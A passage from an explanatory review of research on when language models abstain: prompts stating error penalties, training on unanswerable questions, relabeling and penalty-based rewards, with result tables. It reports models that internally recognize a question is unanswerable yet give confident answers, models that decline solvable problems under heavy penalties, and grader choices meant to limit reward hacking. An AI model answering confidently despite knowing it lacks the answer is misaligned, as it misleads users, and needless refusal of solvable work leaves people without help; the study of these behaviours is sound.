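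How researchers define abstention can change the result. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models about items added to Minecraft after the models' training data ended. Without retrieval, turning on thinking significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly increased it in none. With retrieval, the effect varied between models.

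Many of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed. For instance, when asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, one model replied that the game had no such item, so it would provide 0 points; the correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues don't count such denials as abstentions, because the model cannot verify that the item is absent from the current game. Counting them as abstentions changes the finding about thinking.

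Some reasoning models show signs of recognizing that a question is unanswerable and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning that expressed uncertainty but still ended in a definite answer. They suggest that the reward may favor confident final responses. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not abstain on the unsolvable ones. In the models Tsvilodub and colleagues examined, at most about the first quarter of the reasoning was enough to identify the missing information.

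## Does telling a model the cost of errors make it abstain?

If a model can recognize that it lacks an answer and still give one, an obvious remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the prompt. Two experiments with leading models tried this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for an error was 100 times the reward for a correct answer. In the other, the models abstained more as the penalty rose and their scores improved, but they still answered far too often when the penalty was high.

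The same arithmetic applies to both. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs λ points, an answer with a probability p of being correct earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than λ/(1+λ), where λ is the penalty for an error. This confidence threshold is 50%, 83%, 96% and 99% for penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. A model that always abstains scores zero at any penalty, while a model that always answers scores below zero if its error rate exceeds 1/(1+λ), which is 50% at a penalty of 1 and about 1% at a penalty of 100.

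### Eleven models on three benchmarks

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 prominent models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, on 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and let the model abstain. On GSM8K, the model could write "I don't know" instead of the final number. On the two multiple-choice sets, "I don't know" was a fifth option.

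In four conditions, the prompt also included the points for each outcome and an instruction to give the answer that maximizes the expected reward. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100, depending on the condition. A control condition left the points out.

The models rarely abstained. On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty, and error rates barely changed. On MedQA, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 responses across all conditions.

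A low abstention rate can be correct. The models got 85% to 96% of the GSM8K problems right, and at a penalty of 1 a model should decline only those it will probably get wrong. The failure to abstain is clearer at higher penalties. On MedQA, where error rates ranged from 6% to 36%, a model with 6% errors would score 0.94 − 25 × 0.06, or −0.56 points per question, at a penalty of 25, and one with 36% errors would score about −8.4. At a penalty of 100, the scores would range from about −5 to −35. Always abstaining would have scored zero. Mohamadi and colleagues report that every model scored below zero on MedQA from a penalty of 5 upwards, but by this arithmetic a model with 6% errors would still score about +0.64 at a penalty of 5.

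The exception was GPQA, where accuracy was only 24% to 74% and some models abstained more in response to the penalty. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% in the control condition to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

In one of the paper's examples of model reasoning, a GSM8K problem about two salaries with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 called the wording ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply and then answered 99,076.92, which was marked wrong. One employee earned $40,000, which was 30% more than the other, and if both salaries then rose by 40%, their sum is exactly the model's answer, so the example is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. The paper contrasts this with a successful abstention, in which DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer a problem that requires adding 7, 21 and 12 kittens.

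### Open rubrics and SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the model can tell from it how errors and abstentions affect the score. They propose adding scoring rules to the questions in existing benchmarks, and they tried this on SimpleQA with the same four models as in the earlier experiment.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the wording of the instruction. For a threshold of 75%, it begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. When errors carry no penalty, the instruction is to never abstain and make a best guess.

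This version rewards abstention instead of penalizing errors, but the best policy is the same. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). Thresholds t of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

With one exception, every increase in the threshold made the models abstain more. The table compares their scores with and without the rule in the prompt.

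| | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, unstated | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, unstated | Penalty 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

The unstated scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are estimates based on the models' accuracy and error rates without a rule. For example, GPT-5 was right on 49% of the questions and wrong on 44%, so at a penalty of 9 it would score 0.49 − 9 × 0.44, or about −3.5.

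Stating a penalty of 9 cut the losses of three of the four models by more than half. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four, improved least. Yet every model would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were correct. The model may have overestimated its chances of being correct or failed to apply the 90% threshold, and the score doesn't show which.

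### The consistency check

Kalai and colleagues combined the rule with their consistency check, in which a model abstains if its two answers to a question disagree. Without a stated rule, the check cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. The check cannot raise plain accuracy, which counts only correct answers, because it can withdraw answers but not correct them.

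With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it improved all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the improvement came from a different procedure that Kalai and colleagues used. The rule there was to always answer, so the model picked the better of its two answers, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Stating the rule lets a developer use the cautious procedure when errors are penalized and the other one when they aren't.

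At a penalty of 1, the check also helped when the prompt contained no rule. It raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, a larger gain than from stating the rule. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the check and the stated rule helped about equally. Much of the improvement in the case study therefore comes from a procedure, built around the model, that decides when to abstain.

### Why the results differ

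Difficulty explains some of the contrast. Without a rule, the four models were much less accurate on SimpleQA than the 11 models were on GSM8K, so they had many more doubtful answers to withhold. In the first experiment, too, the stated cost of errors affected abstention most on GPQA. But difficulty doesn't explain why the models never abstained on MedQA, where some got a third of the questions wrong.

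Stating a penalty doesn't reliably make models abstain on harder questions either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on three benchmarks, with stated penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that most of the models usually got wrong, abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. Also telling the models to use their own stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

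That experiment also counts against the idea that newer models simply follow the rule better, because it included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, smaller models from the same families as two in the SimpleQA study. In the first experiment, GPT-4o, one of the oldest models, responded most on GPQA, while the reasoning models were among the least responsive. Size or general ability could still matter. Moon's November 2026 experiment, the most recent, used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. None of the experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

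The kind of question may matter more than its difficulty. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions even without any rule. Those questions are about isolated facts, which a model may fail to recall, whereas reasoning through a science problem nearly always produces some answer. This is only a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied only the kind of question.

The two prompts also differ in wording. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the point values and left the model to work out the confidence threshold, while Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold and told the model to abstain below it. In a small additional test, Kalai and colleagues found similar performance when they stated error penalties instead.

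Moon examined wording more closely, using 500 factual questions and 12 open models (three training stages from each of four families). The table gives the average abstention rate for each text added to the question. "The rule" is the one from the SimpleQA study, with a threshold of 75%.

| Text added to the question | Abstention |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The rule and a request for a reply of a few words | 9% |
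| The rule | 20% |
| The rule as points, with an error costing 3 | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 10% and 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule and a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Stating the rule as points had little effect on abstention, but adding the line that named the reply "I abstain" increased it greatly. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should make a model more cautious, yet abstention fell slightly, by 5.5 percentage points under the plain rule and 0.8 with the extra line. A prompt can therefore make a model abstain often without making it weigh the cost of an error.

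Naming "I don't know" as a possible reply isn't always enough to make a model abstain. It wasn't enough for Mohamadi and colleagues, who named it in every prompt. The same model can also abstain at very different rates in different setups. GPT-4o never abstained on MedQA, but Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which it abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

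### Knowing the odds and using them

To follow a stated threshold, a model must estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested the second step separately by showing a model its own earlier answer, stating the probability that the answer was correct, and asking it whether to give that answer or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

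Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the line that named the reply.

The 12 versions responded more, averaging 0.18, when Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) had earlier found a similar effect. Its prompt for each multiple-choice question listed the points for a correct answer, an error and a refusal. The penalty for an error ranged from eight times the reward for a correct answer to one-eighth of it. According to Moon, leading models refused more as the penalty grew but still departed from the policy with the highest expected score. They chose better when the decision was presented on its own, or when the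 task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

### Can a prompt undo the training?

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none, and they argue for rewarding abstention during training. Their results support only the narrower claim that the prompts they tested had little effect on most of the models and questions they used. In the SimpleQA study, stating the stakes changed how often leading models abstained. Prompts can also reduce abstention. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions.

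In one experiment, Moon found that a prompt could undo training that encouraged abstention. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon preceded the question with a request to reply in a few words, the model answered more than 93%.

The first experiment also can't show that reinforcement learning caused the lack of response, because it didn't compare the same model before and after that training. Moon's experiment allows this comparison for three model families whose last training stage was RLVR. Under the rule with a 75% threshold, abstention after this stage stayed at 70% in OLMo 3, went from 6% to 5% in Tulu 3, and went from 3% to 5% in OLMo 2. The earlier versions hardly responded to the threshold either, so RLVR had little sensitivity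 to remove. Leading reasoning models go through far more reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to them.

Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model, by collecting its confidence in each answer and withholding the answer if that confidence is too low. Wang and colleagues did this after the models had answered, using each model's stated confidence. GPT-5-nano's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from −0.69 to about zero and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and adjusted for penalty size. Gemini 3 Flash still lost points because its stated confidence averaged 89%, far above its accuracy.

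Moon corrected for such overconfidence using a set of questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50%, this external rule clearly beat the prompt that named "I abstain", because the models answered 46% of the questions instead of 7% and still got 71% of those right. The correction didn't always transfer to other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the models scored worse at a threshold of 75% than they would have by abstaining on every question.

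## Can the training questions be changed instead of the reward?

A developer can keep the binary reward and add training questions for which "I don't know" is the correct response. The checker then needs a label for whether each question is answerable. An abstention earns 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 on an answerable one. This rewards a model for recognizing questions that have no answer, but it leaves the incentive to guess on answerable questions that the model can't solve.

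### What the mixture teaches

Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a question is unanswerable with probability u and the model's best answer is correct with probability p. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns p, so the best policy is to abstain when u is greater than p. The two can add up to less than 1, because the model can also get an answerable question wrong. If u is 0.2 and p is 0.3, an answer will be wrong 70% of the time but still earn more on average than abstaining.

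If the model solves questions of this kind with probability c when they have an answer, p equals (1 − u)c. Abstaining then pays when

u > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 47% when c is 90%, 33% when c is 50% and 9% when c is 10%. If the question certainly has an answer, u is zero and guessing raises the expected reward however small c is. Everyone has a birthday, so this kind of training does not discourage a model from guessing birthdays.

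The share of unanswerable questions also matters, because a model that cannot tell them from answerable ones has to use that share as u. If 10% of questions are unanswerable, the model should abstain wherever c is below 11%. At 30% the cutoff is 43%, and at 50% the model should abstain on every question it isn't certain to solve. Accuracy is therefore likely to fall somewhat as the share rises.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, derive the same rule and warn that a weak model may learn to reject everything. To prevent this, they subtract 0.5 from the reward when the model calls a solvable problem unsolvable, which raises the threshold from 9% to 37.5% when c is 10%. The penalty works only if the training data also includes unsolvable problems. When they applied it without any, a 1.7-billion-parameter model detected 4.2% of unsolvable test problems,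 compared with 68.8% without the penalty.

Under GRPO, two abstentions in a group of eight responses to an unanswerable question would each get an advantage of +1.73, as the two correct answers did in the pencil example. If the model doesn't abstain in any of the eight, the group provides no signal. Training can therefore reinforce abstention only if the model already abstains occasionally.

### The "hallucination tax"

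Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this remedy on mathematics problems. To build their dataset, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), they took 40,307 competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them to be unanswerable. The model could delete key information, make it ambiguous, add impossible conditions, ask about something the problem never mentions or remove the question. It could also leave a problem unchanged.

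In one example, the task is to find the number erased from a list of consecutive positive integers, given that the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem specifies that the list starts at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without a specified start, the list could also run from 27 to 44, which would make the erased number 37. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. A model trained with SUM wrote that the starting number and the length of the list were both unknown, and abstained.

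Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% of those rewritten by o3-mini to be properly unanswerable. Even after they discussed the cases they disagreed on, their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the problems take deep mathematical reasoning to judge. The remaining 13% are mislabeled or badly made, so training sometimes rewards the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

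Song and colleagues used PPO to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model once on solvable problems alone and again with 10% of the problems replaced by SUM problems. Every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. They measured abstention on 246 SUM problems that people had verified, 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

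Ordinary training lowered abstention in every model, in some cases by more than 80%. These are relative falls from low starting rates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. The next table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. All figures are percentages, and the last column is a simple average over five sets of solvable mathematics problems.

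| | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SUM | Abstention, SelfAware | Accuracy, solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

For the three larger models, the mixture increased abstention by far more than ordinary training had reduced it, but lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Accuracy fell most on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it dropped by 3 to 10 points. The two larger instruction-tuned models learned to abstain within about 50 training steps. That speed fits the finding in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that models often detect unsolvable problems even without such training.

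The smallest model barely changed when SUM made up 10% of the training problems, but at 30% it abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions. It may have abstained too rarely at first for the smaller share to provide a useful signal. Larger shares reduced accuracy more in some other models. With a 50% share, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. For solvable problems, Song and colleagues report only accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from needless abstention.

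The gains on SelfAware are the most surprising result, because the models had trained only on mathematics. But the test is too narrow to establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. The experiment left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. Nobody knows the answers to the questions that remained, so the results don't show whether the models would decline a question whose answer they had merely failed to learn.

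### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

No model can answer a question about an unspecified number, but one model may know a birthday that another doesn't. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks classify the question, not the reason a particular model cannot answer it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench, for example, has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable.

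Recognizing the two situations seems to depend on different information inside the model. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the signal that separates answerable from unanswerable questions differs from the one that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Peng and colleagues provide the closest test of whether learning to detect unsolvable problems makes a model better at admitting its own limits. Their models could label a problem "unsolvable" or "beyond my capabilities". The unsolvable problems contained contradictions or had no valid solution, such as a maze with every path blocked. All the models received a separate reward for admitting inability on problems they usually failed. Adding unsolvable problems to the training data raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 62.6% to 84.8%, but the share of all problems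 it called beyond its capabilities fell from 7.9% to 7.0%. In Qwen3-1.7B, detection rose from 68.8% to 85.0% and admissions of inability fell from 10.6% to 7.2%.

The second label may have become less common partly because the models now labeled some of those problems unsolvable. But there is no sign that learning to detect contradictions made the models more likely to report that a solvable problem was too hard for them. Detection transferred unevenly to new puzzles. The full training raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 69% to 87% on logic-grid puzzles, but only from 0% to 15.8% on sliding-tile puzzles.

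### Rewarding an explanation

A bare "I don't know" is of limited use to someone who could supply the detail missing from their question. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) therefore rewarded models for naming what was missing. On an unanswerable question, an abstention earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation matched a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. Every correctly formatted response earned another point, which doesn't affect how answering compares with abstaining.

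With g as the chance that the explanation passes, the model should abstain when

u(0.3 + 0.7g) > (1 − u)(1 + c)

If c and g are both 50%, u must exceed about 70%. Without the penalty, and with full credit for every correct abstention, u would have to exceed 33%. When a question certainly has an answer, this reward favors guessing over abstaining, even if the guess has no chance of being correct.

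Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture containing about 30% unanswerable SUM problems. Their test set, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, fact-checking and other fields. The table shows the results in percent.

| | Accuracy, answerable | Abstention, answerable | Abstention, unanswerable | Abstention with correct explanation |
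|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Full method (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

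The small model abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 did, and explained more of them correctly. It also abstained on more than twice as many answerable questions. Removing the penalty for needless abstention raised its abstention rate on answerable questions to 36.2%, as expected from the warning about weak models.

Zhai and colleagues describe performance on answerable questions as preserved, which is true relative to the original model. But accuracy on these questions was 10.3 points lower than with the same training without unanswerable questions. The error rate was also lower, at 22.4% instead of 32.0%, so slightly more than half of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers. Random abstention would have replaced correct answers about two-thirds of the time, so the model was only a little better than chance at declining the answerable questions it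 would have missed.

Transfer to other tests was mixed. On a modified set of multiple-choice questions called Abstain-QA, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 35.8% to 60.6% in the part about well-known and obscure entities, but barely changed in the part based on academic exams, from 15.0% to 14.6%.

The reward for explanations depends on the model that grades them. Zhai and colleagues chose a strict grader with 3 billion parameters to limit reward hacking. Of 174 explanations for SUM problems, it accepted 61, while the stronger o4-mini accepted 153. The strict grader rarely accepted an explanation that o4-mini rejected, but it withheld the extra 0.7 from most of those that o4-mini accepted. This makes the reward sparse, and without the initial fine-tuning the trained model gave a correct explanation for only 8.5% of unanswerable questions.

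Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct explanations from 37.0% to 50.2% without this part of the reward and to 55.1% with it, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on it. Those final figures depend on o4-mini's judgment and on reference explanations generated with DeepSeek-V3.

### Relabeling questions the model misses

A developer can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer by making "I don't know" the correct response to those questions too. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-Tuning*, using supervised fine-tuning, before RLVR became common. They asked the model every training question once and compared its answers with those in the dataset. In the main version, they kept the correct answer in the training text and added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answers to the questions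 the model had missed with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown".

The variant made models more reliable when they answered, but they declined many questions they could have answered. On MMLU exam questions, LLaMA-13B answered 42.5% and got 57.5% of those right. That is about 24% of all the questions, down from 41.4% before training.

Training on unknown answers carried over to unanswerable questions. Models trained with the main version declined 87% to 99% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, compared with 1% to 35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. But none of Zhang and colleagues' three test sets included answerable questions (like Song and colleagues, they used only the unanswerable part of SelfAware), so models that were overcautious in general would also have scored high.

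Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, tested relabeling on trivia questions. It cut Llama-3-8B's error rate from 33.2% to 13.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 66.8% to 45.4%. The researchers identify two causes of the lost accuracy. First, similar questions can get opposite labels if the model knows one answer but not the other, which makes it hard to learn when to answer. Second, the labels go out of date because fine-tuning improves the model's answers. In one test, fine-tuning on material the model already knew raised the probability of the correct answer on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 50%.

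Their own method leaves out questions on which the model is improving and takes the model's certainty into account. On the trivia questions, it lowered the error rate further, to 10.9%, but accuracy also fell, to 43.5%. Labels on unanswerable questions don't become outdated, since a problem with a missing number stays unanswerable however much the model learns.

More sampling makes the initial labels more accurate. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of R-Tuning that relabeled a question only if the model missed it in all 256 attempts. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time would have a 92% chance of keeping its original label. The results still depended on the model. This version gave Qwen3-8B the best balance of correct and needless abstentions on two of the test sets, but it was the weakest method for Llama-3.1-8B.

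Even when the initial labels are accurate, the replacement variant teaches a model to keep declining questions it has since become able to answer. A reward that gives some credit for abstaining on any question, and more for a correct answer, doesn't need fixed labels.

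## How does paying for abstention change the best policy?

With an error penalty, a wrong answer loses points and an abstention doesn't, so the best response to each question depends on the model's chance of getting it right. This means nobody has to decide in advance which questions the model should decline.

### The confidence threshold

The ternary reward applies during training the same scoring that researchers had stated in prompts. Answering again earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which equals

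(1 + λ)p − λ

and is above zero when p exceeds the confidence threshold, λ/(1+λ). At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Guessing is therefore no longer a dominant choice, and the model has to learn to sort questions by its chance of answering them correctly.

C. K. Chow derived this threshold rule in 1970, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, for recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the system should reject an input if its most probable label has a probability of at most 1 − c. Under the ternary reward, an abstention loses 1 point relative to a correct answer, and a wrong answer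 loses 1 + λ. Dividing both losses by 1 + λ makes c equal to 1/(1 + λ), and 1 − c is then the threshold above.

Applying the rule doesn't require an exact probability. When c is 0.2, it is enough to know that a label is more than 80% likely, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. But an error in the estimate matters if it puts the probability on the wrong side of the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against relying on Chow's rule when the confidence scores are estimates, as a language model's are. With a penalty of 3, a model with 90% confidence in its answers but only 60% accuracy loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, instead of gaining the 0.6 its confidence implies. The proof of the threshold rule in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*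 (2026) therefore assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated.

### Penalties and partial credit

The rule in the SimpleQA prompts set the threshold through partial credit for abstaining. More generally, if a correct answer earns a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, answering is better when

p > (b − c) / (a − c)

The right-hand side is how far the abstention reward lies from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a correct one, as a fraction of the distance between them. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer give three-quarters, and so do rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0. Kalai and colleagues call the two versions "strategically equivalent".

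Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but they can train a model differently. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so both versions produce identical advantages. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the penalty version produces advantages 1 + λ times as large, or ten times as large at a penalty of 9.

### The 100-question example with penalties

The earlier example had 60 questions that the model answers correctly 95% of the time, 20 at 50% and 20 at 10%. The table shows the scores of the same three policies, and of a fourth that never answers, at different penalties.

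| Error penalty | Threshold | Answer everything | Answer if the chance is at least 50% | Answer only if the chance is 95% | Never answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69 | 67 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 38 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −24 | 28 | 48 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | −50 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 95.2% | −551 | −193 | −3 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the most cautious policy that still answers some questions scores 12 points below the one that always answers. It leads 54 to 38 at a penalty of 1, and 48 to −24 at a penalty of 3. Answering the 40 questions it skips would add 12 correct answers and 28 errors, for a net change of 12 − 28λ points at penalty λ. The two policies therefore tie when λ is about 0.43. At that penalty, the threshold for answering is 30%, the same as the model's accuracy on the skipped questions.

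Skipping all 40 treats them alike, though half are much easier than the others. For penalties between 0.11 and 1, the best policy is to answer the 50% questions and skip the 10% ones. At a penalty of exactly 1, answering a 50% question earns zero on average, the same as skipping it, so this policy ties with skipping all 40 at 54.

At a penalty of 20, even the easiest questions fall just short of the threshold, so the best policy is to abstain on every question. A model that always abstains may therefore be maximizing its reward correctly, if the penalty is too high for its accuracy.

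### Reinforced Hesitation

After finding that stated penalties had little effect on most models, Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. The solver has to work out which are knights from what they say. For instance, an inhabitant who claims that Victoria is both a knight and a knave must be a knave. A puzzle with five inhabitants has 32 possible solutions and one with seven has 128, so a blind guess is rarely right. Most wrong answers probably come from mistakes in reasoning.

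Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, six times with Dr. GRPO, using penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training set had 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants, with two easy puzzles for every hard one. The prompt in every run included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model wasn't confident.

Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained, and about 15% of its answers were still wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut errors below 2%. The models trained with them abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, although the prompts didn't label difficulty. Accuracy on the puzzles the models answered rose from 84% without a penalty to 95% at a penalty of 1, 97% at 2 and more than 99% at 10.

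In the run with a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of 312, but on only 10% by step 300. Its abstention rate on hard puzzles stayed above 95% throughout. The model could still solve easy puzzles while it was abstaining on them, since it later went back to answering them.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which wasn't the best policy even with a 95.2% threshold for answering. When Mohamadi and colleagues used the same penalty to score a model trained with a penalty of 10, it earned 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with zero for always abstaining. The same base model could therefore have learned a better policy. Training missed it, possibly because a group in which every response abstains has no reward differences to learn from, the kind of failure that *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyzes.

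Because responses had a length limit, some of the abstentions may reflect a shortage of space more than doubt about an answer. A response that ran past 4,096 tokens or broke the required format was penalized 1.5 times as heavily as a wrong answer, and the untrained model hit the limit on about 90% of hard puzzles. Abstaining let a model stop before the limit. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions. The stated reason was effort or time in 59% of them, and that the puzzle was too hard in 23%.

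The penalty also made the model give up on puzzles it could solve. After training without a penalty, it solved one puzzle on every attempt, but after training with a penalty of 10, it declined the same puzzle in 72% of attempts. In one of the attempts where it declined, its reasoning matched a successful solution until one step before the end.

### Competition mathematics and medical questions

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The results on 2,538 validation problems, in percent, were:

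| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered accuracy by 19 points and errors by only 2.5 points. That is roughly consistent with the thresholds, which are 83% and 91%, because about 88% of the answers lost between those two models were correct. The step from 1 to 2 fits less well. About 90% of the lost answers were correct, whereas a well-calibrated model would have given up only answers with a 50% to 67% chance of being correct.

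Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models abstained on the right problems by looking at how often the unpenalized model solved those problems. It solved 33.6% of the problems that the λ=1 model usually declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems. At a penalty of 10, the declined set was much larger, and the unpenalized model solved 75.2% of it.

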